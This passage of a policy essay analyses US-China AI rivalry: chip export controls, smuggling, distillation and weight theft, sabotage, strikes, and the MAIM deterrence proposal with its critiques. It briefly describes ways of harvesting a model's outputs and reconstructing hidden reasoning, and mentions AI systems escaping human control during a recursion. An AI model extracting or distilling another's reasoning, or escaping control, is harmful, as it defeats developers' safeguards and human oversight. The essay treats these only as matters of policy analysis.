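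Trade offers a second explanation. According to GZERO Media, Trump's 2025 trade war provoked "massive – and effective – Chinese retaliation", after which he backed down and the two countries agreed on a truce and a series of summits. On this account, the talks grew out of a failed American attempt at compellence. *Contra Schelling* argues more generally that the two countries now depend on each other in too many ways for coercion by the stronger power to work as it did in the Cold War. Trade also explains why the first AI session took place among tariff negotiators.

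Asia Times (2026) reports a third account, from Chinese state media, that Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. This account is as self-serving as Bessent's. Each government says the other entered the talks out of weakness, and neither has published evidence of who asked first or why.

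Bessent may still be partly right. A country that is behind has some reason to talk, because it can learn how the leader tests its models and may hope that shared rules will slow the leader down. But China would then be talking for what it could gain, not to escape a threat. Bessent's later remarks fit that explanation better than they fit American pressure. In November he said that the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition".

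China does not seem to have made the agreement in exchange for chips either. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still agreed to human control. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, as China builds up its own suppliers. GZERO Media counters that the smuggling of American chips shows how much China still depends on them. If Bessent is right about the orders, Washington has less to offer with chips of that grade than Anthropic's argument assumes.

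A substantial Chinese concession, such as accepting inspections or a limit on training, would be better evidence for the claim if it followed a specific American threat or offer. The next occasion for one is close. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December, a few weeks before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

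## Stopping a rival from building AGI: export controls, sabotage and strikes

Export controls, sabotage and air strikes do not require China's consent, unlike an inspection agreement or a limit on training. They therefore appeal to people who doubt, as Amodei did in January 2026, that anyone could persuade an autocracy to stop building powerful AI.

These measures are forms of brute force, so they do not depend on a credible threat, but they require intelligence about the rival's programme and the means to interfere with it. The government must also be able to keep interfering, because a rival that still wants AGI will look for new suppliers and rebuild what it has lost.

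### Counterproliferation and nonproliferation

"Counterproliferation" became an official American term in December 1993, when Defense Secretary Les Aspin launched the Defense Counterproliferation Initiative. Two years earlier, inspectors had discovered that Iraq was running a secret nuclear weapons programme despite having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Aspin expected diplomacy and export controls to fail again somewhere, and he wanted American forces to be able to find and destroy such weapons and to fight an opponent that already had them. Like Aspin's initiative, Amodei's call for drones and cyberdefences against an adversary's AI is partly a plan for what to do if prevention fails.

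Nonproliferation by agreement depends on consent. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. A government that consents lets inspectors into its facilities and has a reason to keep its word, and force can't achieve either of these. There is no such treaty for AGI. Suppliers of nuclear technology have long used export controls to support the 1968 treaty, but the American chip controls do not support any agreement that China has joined.

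### Stopping, delaying and staying ahead

People who want to "hold China back" may mean delaying its AGI, lengthening the lead over it, or stopping it from building AGI. Suppose the leading state would reach AGI in January 2029 and its rival 18 months later. If controls delay the rival by a year, the lead grows to 30 months. If the leading state then spends an extra year on safety work, the lead returns to 18 months, although the rival still arrives a year late. If the leading state instead leaves its rival alone and builds AGI six months sooner, the lead grows to 24 months with no delay to the rival. Stopping the rival would mean keeping it from reaching AGI for as long as the policy lasted.

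Anthropic's May 2026 paper openly supports a "safe, near-term lead" over the Chinese Communist Party. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told senators that the main question was how to keep China behind in the key technologies "for as long as possible". In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He called that "almost irrelevant", because he expected the critical period to come between 2026 and 2030. This suggests that he was not trying to stop China permanently.

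Critics see a more ambitious aim. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes Amodei's 2024 phrase "blocking or delaying" adversaries and connects it with a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first wins. It predicts that neither the United States nor China will let the other get there first without responding. The critics' reading goes beyond what Amodei requests, but his view of the technology gives it some support. If the first country to build self-improving AI may become impossible to catch, delaying a rival beyond that point has nearly the same effect as stopping it, and Chinese officials who share his view have little reason to distinguish between the two.

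The possible measures, from the least to the most forceful, make different demands on the state that uses them.

| Measure | What the state must know | What it must be able to reach | Why it must keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply denial | Who is buying chips, and for whom | Suppliers and data centres in many countries | Smugglers and brokers find new routes |
| Protection against theft and distillation | Who is copying its models | The systems of its own companies | Copiers change their methods |
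| Covert sabotage | How a particular system works inside | The rival's networks or suppliers | Engineers find and repair the damage |
| Military strike | Where the important sites are | Defended sites in the rival's territory | The rival rebuilds, perhaps underground |

### The chip controls in force

The United States tries to control finished chips, chipmaking machines, and the remote use of chips in other countries. It bars Nvidia's newest generations, Blackwell and Rubin, from China, as The Indian Express reports in *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has individually considered applications to sell the older H200 to China.

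Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers buy, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the buyers must follow screening procedures. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to late October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

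These checks require good intelligence about buyers, and officials have not always had it. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found an empty building at its address near Beijing, and company records linked its owners to a restricted investment firm.

The November 2026 rule, in force since the 19th, is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they cannot buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the owner later uses them this way.

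The threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little for a frontier developer. In early 2025, Amodei thought DeepSeek already had about 50,000 chips of various kinds.

The rule is not a complete ban, since officials will review applications case by case, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, so any effect on Chinese models will come later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, presents the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around existing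 restrictions and does not claim that it will stop Chinese AI (BIS, 2026).

Congress may soon go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips go. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

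Allies matter because China still buys a great deal from them. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, Eastland reports. The Commerce Department has said it may use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The United States may therefore have to threaten its allies to deny China supplies, even though supply denial does not require China itself to yield to a threat.

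### What the controls have achieved

The clearest evidence concerns the supply of computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing. If Nvidia's output tripled from 2026 to 2027, these percentages would mean that Huawei's rose by half.

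Quality is a problem for China too. Chhabra said in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's newer system for connecting chips transfers data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's, although Huawei is catching up.

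China still gets some of the hardware that the export controls are meant to deny it. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, reports that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China. The Indian Express reports that researchers have found numerical "fingerprints" in leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on banned Blackwell chips.

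Amodei expected some smuggling. He told ChinaTalk that smugglers could plausibly supply tens of thousands of chips but not a million, because a purchase that large would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide. His argument depends on frontier models continuing to need ever more chips, so it would be weak if developers learned to train them with far fewer.

Computing power matters here only because it affects how soon China can build a given model. ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese models were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American work closely. The larger figure draws on the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Based on past progress, the institute estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power, after counting what the Chinese rent abroad, should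 give it a lead of about 13 months. It thinks unauthorised distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

A rough calculation shows how large an advantage the United States would need for the 12- to 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage would add about three and a quarter months. If Chinese developers could not follow American work at all, a 12-month lead would need an advantage of about 13 to 1, less than the United States has now. An 18-month lead would need about 46 to 1, and a 24-month lead nearly 170 to 1. A 12-month lead therefore looks attainable if the United States can prevent copying, but a 24-month lead looks very ambitious unless leads grow by themselves once AI does much of the research, as Anthropic expects.

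These numbers are uncertain. Nobody has observed a world in which China could not follow American developers, and the institute had little direct evidence about distillation. Anthropic cites another study, which puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 after tighter controls. The institute finds 16 to 1 even before tighter controls, so the two studies must use different counting methods. The estimate of the present lag may also be too low, because researchers usually date a model by its public release. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for a while, so ChinaTalk would add about two months.

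A short lag today is also weak evidence that the controls are failing. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes two ways to measure the lag: how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most estimates use the first because the second requires a forecast. But if China lost access to chips tomorrow, the first measure would not change at once, because China's present models would be no worse. The damage would appear only as its next models arrived late.

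### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

According to the Business Times, the strongest argument against the controls is that they shield Huawei from competition with Nvidia in its home market, where it can expand production and improve its chips. The Cairo Review goes further and argues that controls have accelerated Chinese technology while costing American and allied companies money they could have spent on research.

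Anthropic replies that Beijing was already committed to self-sufficiency. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip fund years before the controls of October 2022. Despite this funding, Chinese companies still cannot make enough advanced memory chips, and they lack the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits.

Events in 2026 mostly support Anthropic on this point. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing restricted the imports to favour domestic chips. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Beijing was protecting Huawei's market on its own initiative,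 so removing the American controls would not necessarily have opened that market. A critic can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers.

The rest of the disagreement is largely about timing. Amodei estimates that China would catch up in chips between about 2035 and 2040. If AGI arrives by 2030, a strong Chinese chip industry would come too late to affect who builds it first. If AGI takes until the late 2030s, the controls would have lengthened the American lead too early and helped China become self-sufficient in chips by the time the lead mattered most.

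China can also withhold supplies. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had earlier banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons. It then suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire at the end of November.

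### Distillation and theft

Distillation is one part of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind the leader. Drafting also includes buying training data months later at a lower price, reading about new techniques, and stealing secrets. One distillation campaign, which ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges with an American model.

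The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

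ChinaTalk describes several ways to collect training data from models such as Claude. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Researchers have shown that a model can reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, many of its actions happen on the customer's machine, where the customer can record them. Coding is also the skill that matters most for building better AI.

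Experts disagree about how much China would lose if distillation ended. Drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. He says the largest gains come from this practice. Chinese experts could write the preparatory material themselves, though it would take more money and effort. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the campaigns reported by Anthropic "very mixed". If both sources are right, blocking distillation would slow China by less than the institute's 6.5 months.

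Some ways of following a leading laboratory are almost impossible to prevent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Once one laboratory has shown that something works, others know that the effort is worthwhile. To deny China this knowledge, an American company would have to hide its achievements as well as its methods, and it could not do that while selling the product.

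Theft is more dangerous than distillation because the thief gets the whole model. A trained model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and a spy who copies them avoids having to train the model. The leading state then loses its lead in that model, although it may still have more computing power to run it and build the next one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 kinds of attack that a company would have to consider. They thought protecting against the most capable states would probably require help from government security agencies.

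Better security does not threaten China or require cooperation from foreign governments. It preserves a lead but does not stop China from developing its own models. US policy on security has not been entirely consistent. The November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, and with it the export control on the weights of the most advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

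### Covert sabotage

The best-known act of sabotage against a nuclear programme is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. It attacked centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The malware changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings.

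Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, probably because of the Stuxnet attack. Some American officials estimated that the attack had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), thought the effect had been much smaller, since Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing, and that discovering Stuxnet had led Iran to protect its systems better. On either view, Stuxnet delayed the programme, but Iran did not give up enrichment.

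The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz, and the same weapon was of little use once Iran knew about it. Someone who wanted to sabotage an AI project could corrupt its training data or introduce faults into its software. Engineers might take the result for one of the ordinary failures that they see all the time. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so once they have found the fault they can restart from the last good copy. (MAIM would turn such sabotage from a secret act into an announced threat.)

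### What happened after strikes on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for a bomb and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme at the time. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began one in secret, with far more money and staff, and concentrated on enriching uranium instead. It took the 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections to end that programme.

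Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam would probably have sought a bomb anyway, and that he still did not have one when he invaded Kuwait nine years later. A strike does not always lead to a larger programme. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and Syria did not rebuild it. But Syria depended on foreign technology, whereas China trains its own engineers and builds its own models.

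Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites again in June 2025, this time openly, and killed several leading scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan. President Trump said the attack had obliterated the sites. American military intelligence estimated in a leaked early assessment that it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

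Before the attack, international inspectors estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where the material was. The strikes destroyed equipment but left outsiders knowing less about what remained, which would make another attack harder to plan.

The strikes also did not settle the matter. The Straits Times reports that 17 months later, in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump was still insisting that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon". In December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an analyst as saying that Trump wanted Congress to continue funding "the Iran war". A state that starts with one strike may end up with a much longer commitment.

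For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. These conditions fit the United States and China fairly well.

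Yet the United States did not attack when it last considered attacking a Chinese programme. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about acting against China's nuclear facilities, but Soviet leaders showed no interest. The next year, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it now has hundreds.

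### How an AI programme differs from a nuclear one

Supply denial may work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Several countries learned to build centrifuges, but ASML is still the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make advanced chips. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that cannot replace them falls behind. Most of the other differences between AI and nuclear programmes make a rival's AI programme harder to stop.

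Uranium enrichment and AI both have civilian uses, but inspectors can tell civilian uranium from weapons material by measuring how enriched it is. Power stations usually need enrichment of about 3% to 5%, and a bomb normally needs around 90%. A data centre, however, can use the same chips to train a powerful model one month and serve banks and hospitals the next. American officials faced this problem when they wrote the November rule, and they exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, but an air strike on a data centre could not spare its civilian work.

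A finished model is also much easier to preserve than a stock of uranium. Its developers can store copies in several places, so bombing the data centre where they trained it would not destroy it. An attacker would have to act before training was complete, or destroy enough computing power to stop the rival from running the model at a useful scale.

Extending the American lead substantially by destroying data centres could require a very large attack, because China has many of them and its companies rent others abroad. On the Institute for Progress's figures, destroying half of China's computing power would double the American advantage but add only about three and a quarter months to the lead. Destroying 90% would add about 11 months. These are averages, and an attack on the largest sites during an important training run could do more harm. But some of the computing power is in countries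 such as Malaysia, so the United States would have to attack a friendly state to destroy it.

The leading state would also have trouble deciding when to attack. Seismic stations can detect a nuclear test, and inspectors can report how highly a country has enriched its uranium, but AGI has no comparable sign. The leading state might wait for proof until after the rival had copied the model, or act on suspicion and start a war over a model that turned out to be no better than its own.

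Finally, China could retaliate in ways that Iraq and Syria could not. It could fire missiles at American bases, attack American networks or cut off mineral exports, and its nuclear weapons would make every further step more dangerous. It could also strike the factories in Taiwan that make most of the advanced chips for American AI companies, disrupting much of the supply that the American lead depends on.

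## Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

A state can threaten to attack a rival's data centres, rather than actually attack them, and hope that the rival holds back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy around such threats. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). Wang led Scale AI at the time and later moved to Meta.

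The three called their central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and described it as deterrence. It is hard to classify, because the threat is meant to keep a rival from building something, which is the aim of counterproliferation. MAIM also gives the state that is behind the most reason to make threats, whereas in most of the cases so far the leading state made them.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

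Suppose the democracy with the 18-month lead is close to building superintelligence and its rival knows this. If the democracy keeps control of the system, it may soon have weapons the rival cannot counter, perhaps including a defence that stops nuclear missiles. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. Either way, the rival's leaders have reason to fear for their survival, and they cannot rely on a promise of good behaviour. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

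The most dangerous moment is what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A short lead could then become a very large one. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast as before, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace.

The rival would therefore spy on the project and begin to interfere if it expected a recursion. It might secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, then destroy them or their power supply. As a last step, it would attack targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show that the rival is serious and give the leading state a chance to stop.

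Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already do much of this. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. If every major power can wreck the others' projects, none will bid for dominance, because none can expect to succeed.

States would have to maintain this balance by discussing which projects they consider intolerable, accepting some inspection, not protecting their AI projects so heavily that others panic, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the balance lasts for some years, until states can agree on a more verifiable arrangement.

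### Retaliation and prevention

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear arrangement that inspired the name MAIM, each side can build and keep its weapons but knows that the other would answer an attack with one of its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple model of why this discourages a first strike. In it, V is the value of disarming the enemy, π is the probability that the strike succeeds, D is the destruction that the attacker suffers if it fails, and I is the resources that the strike uses. The expected value of striking is πV − (1 − π)D − I, which is positive only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

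With D at 1,000 and I at 10, an attacker with a 90% chance of disarming its enemy would strike for a prize worth at least about 122. If the enemy's hidden submarines reduced that chance to 10%, the prize would have to be worth at least 9,100. Secure means of retaliation thus make it safe for both sides to wait.

For a race to AGI, by contrast, the model assumes that the first state to build AGI it can control will dominate the other completely, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. Waiting is then dangerous, and a threat to punish the winner afterwards is worthless. MAIM follows from a similar assumption about superintelligence. If a state could not respond once its rival had superintelligence, it has to act before then.

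In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that support nuclear deterrence but are or may be missing for AI.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Its equivalent for AI projects |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event | Progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps |
| Sensors can see missiles coming | Developers may hide their work, and outsiders may misjudge it |
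| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker could use AI to imitate another country's hackers |
| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack with advanced AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | AI systems may escape human control |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments think about AI in this way |

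Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A government deciding whether to begin a project only has to expect that somebody will sabotage it, without knowing who. This is a good answer on attribution and on surviving a first strike, but it does not help with visibility, since a state trying to prevent something needs earlier and better warning than one planning to retaliate after an attack.

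### Deterrence, compellence or brute force?

In Schelling's terms, a threat of sabotage is deterrence if the rival has not begun a superintelligence project, because it can comply by not starting one. The threat is compellence if a project is already under way and the rival must stop it to comply. A state that carries out the sabotage regardless of what the rival decides is using brute force.

But states may disagree about whether a project has begun. If the red line is fully autonomous AI research, a threat made before such research exists is deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI's self-improvement has arguably entered its early stages, given how much engineering AI coding agents do. If Beijing drew the line at AI that contributes heavily to AI research, its threat would be compellent, because it would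 have to make American companies stop something they do every day.

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Satellites and customs records can reveal these far more reliably than they can reveal a research team's work. But the factories and data centres already exist, so unless the line were set above present levels, states would have to demand that their rivals dismantle some of them. States therefore tend to need compellence to enforce a line that outsiders can see easily, because the lines that require only deterrence are hard to see.

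Poor visibility can also lead the two sides to classify the same threat differently. American officials might believe that their researchers still direct the work, while Chinese intelligence concludes that AI now does all of it. Beijing would then think it was enforcing a red line it had already set, while Washington would think Beijing was making a new demand.

The same threat of sabotage is weaker as compellence than as deterrence, because a state that has already spent money on a project saves less by stopping. Suppose that a successful project is worth 100 to a state, costs 20, and is worth nothing if sabotage ruins it. Before spending anything, the state will hold back if it thinks sabotage has more than an 80% chance of success. Once it has spent 15, stopping saves only 5, so it will continue unless it thinks that chance is above 95%.

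Now suppose the prize is worth 1,000, as it might be if superintelligence brings dominance. Sabotage would then need a 98% chance of success to deter the state, even if it had not yet spent anything. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project, because no attack is likely to reach all the hardware. In exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either.

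A state could strengthen its threat by adding punishment, such as attacks on ports or power stations. This would move MAIM from deterrence by denial towards deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to get out of control. In a related objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses its project whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

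Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then. A state determined to continue would have to spend money and time on protection, and might choose slower methods that alarm its rivals less. They also see the lower steps of the ladder as communication. On this account, a cyberattack can be both brute force and compellence, since it delays the project directly and signals that worse will follow unless the project stops.

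### Delaney's version of the argument

Oscar Delaney, who wrote the earlier criticism with Peter Wildeford, later made the argument's weak points easier to find by reducing it to three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that this belief will lead China to sabotage American projects. The third is that the United States will respond to the sabotage by backing down rather than risking a world war. Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, but notes that Russia might have more reason to act because it cannot compete in AI itself.

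One possible conclusion is descriptive, that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. Another is normative, that people should want this outcome because the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together while each can sabotage the other. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the outcome bad.

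Delaney puts about 70% on his claim about Chinese expectations, 60% on Chinese sabotage and 60% on American acquiescence, which multiply to about 25%. The result is sensitive to small changes in these estimates, since 80% for each claim would give 51% and 50% for each would give about 13%. He also sets a low bar by counting the sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by six months, which would still leave the democracy a year ahead in the 18-month example.

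#### Would China expect to lose its power?

The best reason to believe that China would threaten to sabotage an American superintelligence project is the prospect of AI recursively improving itself, which could give the United States dominance. American developers might also lose control of their system, which would be no better for China.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason for doubt. Delaney points out that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every launcher would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or intercept every missile, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. China might also steal the American model, which would prevent a large gap from opening.

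However, Delaney's claim is about what Chinese leaders expect, and they may be wrong in either direction. He notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that present methods lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might not see the danger in time. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. But the hostile reaction of the *Global Times* to Amodei's September essay suggests that suspicion of American motives is easy to find. A very fast recursion might also be over before China noticed, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

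#### Would China act?

Delaney lists possible attacks, starting with hacking training runs, then hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, missile strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before it.

A government that expects to lose its sovereignty may take great risks to keep it. It also has little reason to trust an American promise of restraint, which is part of the wider commitment problem. Delaney suggests an unusual assurance in which the United States would train its system to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits.

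Fear of escalation is the strongest reason not to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile fired at a data centre in Virginia would be far more provocative. Governments also regard training AI as normal business and bombing a company's buildings as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies readily spy on a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it.

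The evidence is therefore much better for the bottom of the ladder than for the top. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defends MAIM argues that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If so, theft may be China's most attractive option, since it gives China the model and is far less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

#### Would the United States give way?

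Delaney thinks that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China would probably offer to limit its own AI as part of a settlement. An American president could also present a slowdown as a response to safety concerns at home, which would make it less humiliating.

But the United States may not believe the threat. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing. American politicians might also regard any concession as weakness. The United States could move its AI work to protected underground sites or spread it among many smaller ones, but this would take time and money, and China might catch up meanwhile. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in American models, and the claim alone might make generals reluctant to use them.

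China would also have to do a great deal of physical damage. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, it would have to destroy a little over 70% of American computing power to cut the American lead by six months, which would take more than one or two well-placed explosions.

### Seeing a recursion from outside

All three claims assume that each side knows roughly what the other is building. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), considers this the proposal's most serious weakness. A state might attack over harmless work, or miss a real bid for dominance until it was too late.

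Spies and satellites can count chips, power lines and data centres. A better algorithm or a more efficient way of using data may matter just as much, but leaves little physical evidence. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A large purchase of chips can also cause a false alarm, because the buyer may be planning an ordinary cloud service.

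Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 projects, 50 of them dangerous, and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong, and it would still miss five dangerous projects. Analysts could demand stronger evidence, but they would then miss more dangerous projects. A government that believes one missed project would end its independence will be tempted to tolerate the false alarms.

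Arnold also argues that progress may be hard to monitor because it may come in bursts too fast for intelligence collection to follow, and many laboratories in many places may contribute to it. The two countries also have unequal chances of seeing it. American laboratories have been easier to penetrate, while Chinese ones have closer ties to a state with strong counterintelligence, though Chinese companies publish many of their models. A spy who can tell how far a laboratory has got can often steal its methods too, and the laboratory's government cannot know which the spy came to do.

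Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because sabotage is supposed to be the punishment for crossing a line, and the state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed it. The state could instead threaten to attack something it can already see, such as an ordinary data centre, unless its rival admits inspectors. That would be compellence, with all the difficulties of demanding access to a rival's laboratories.

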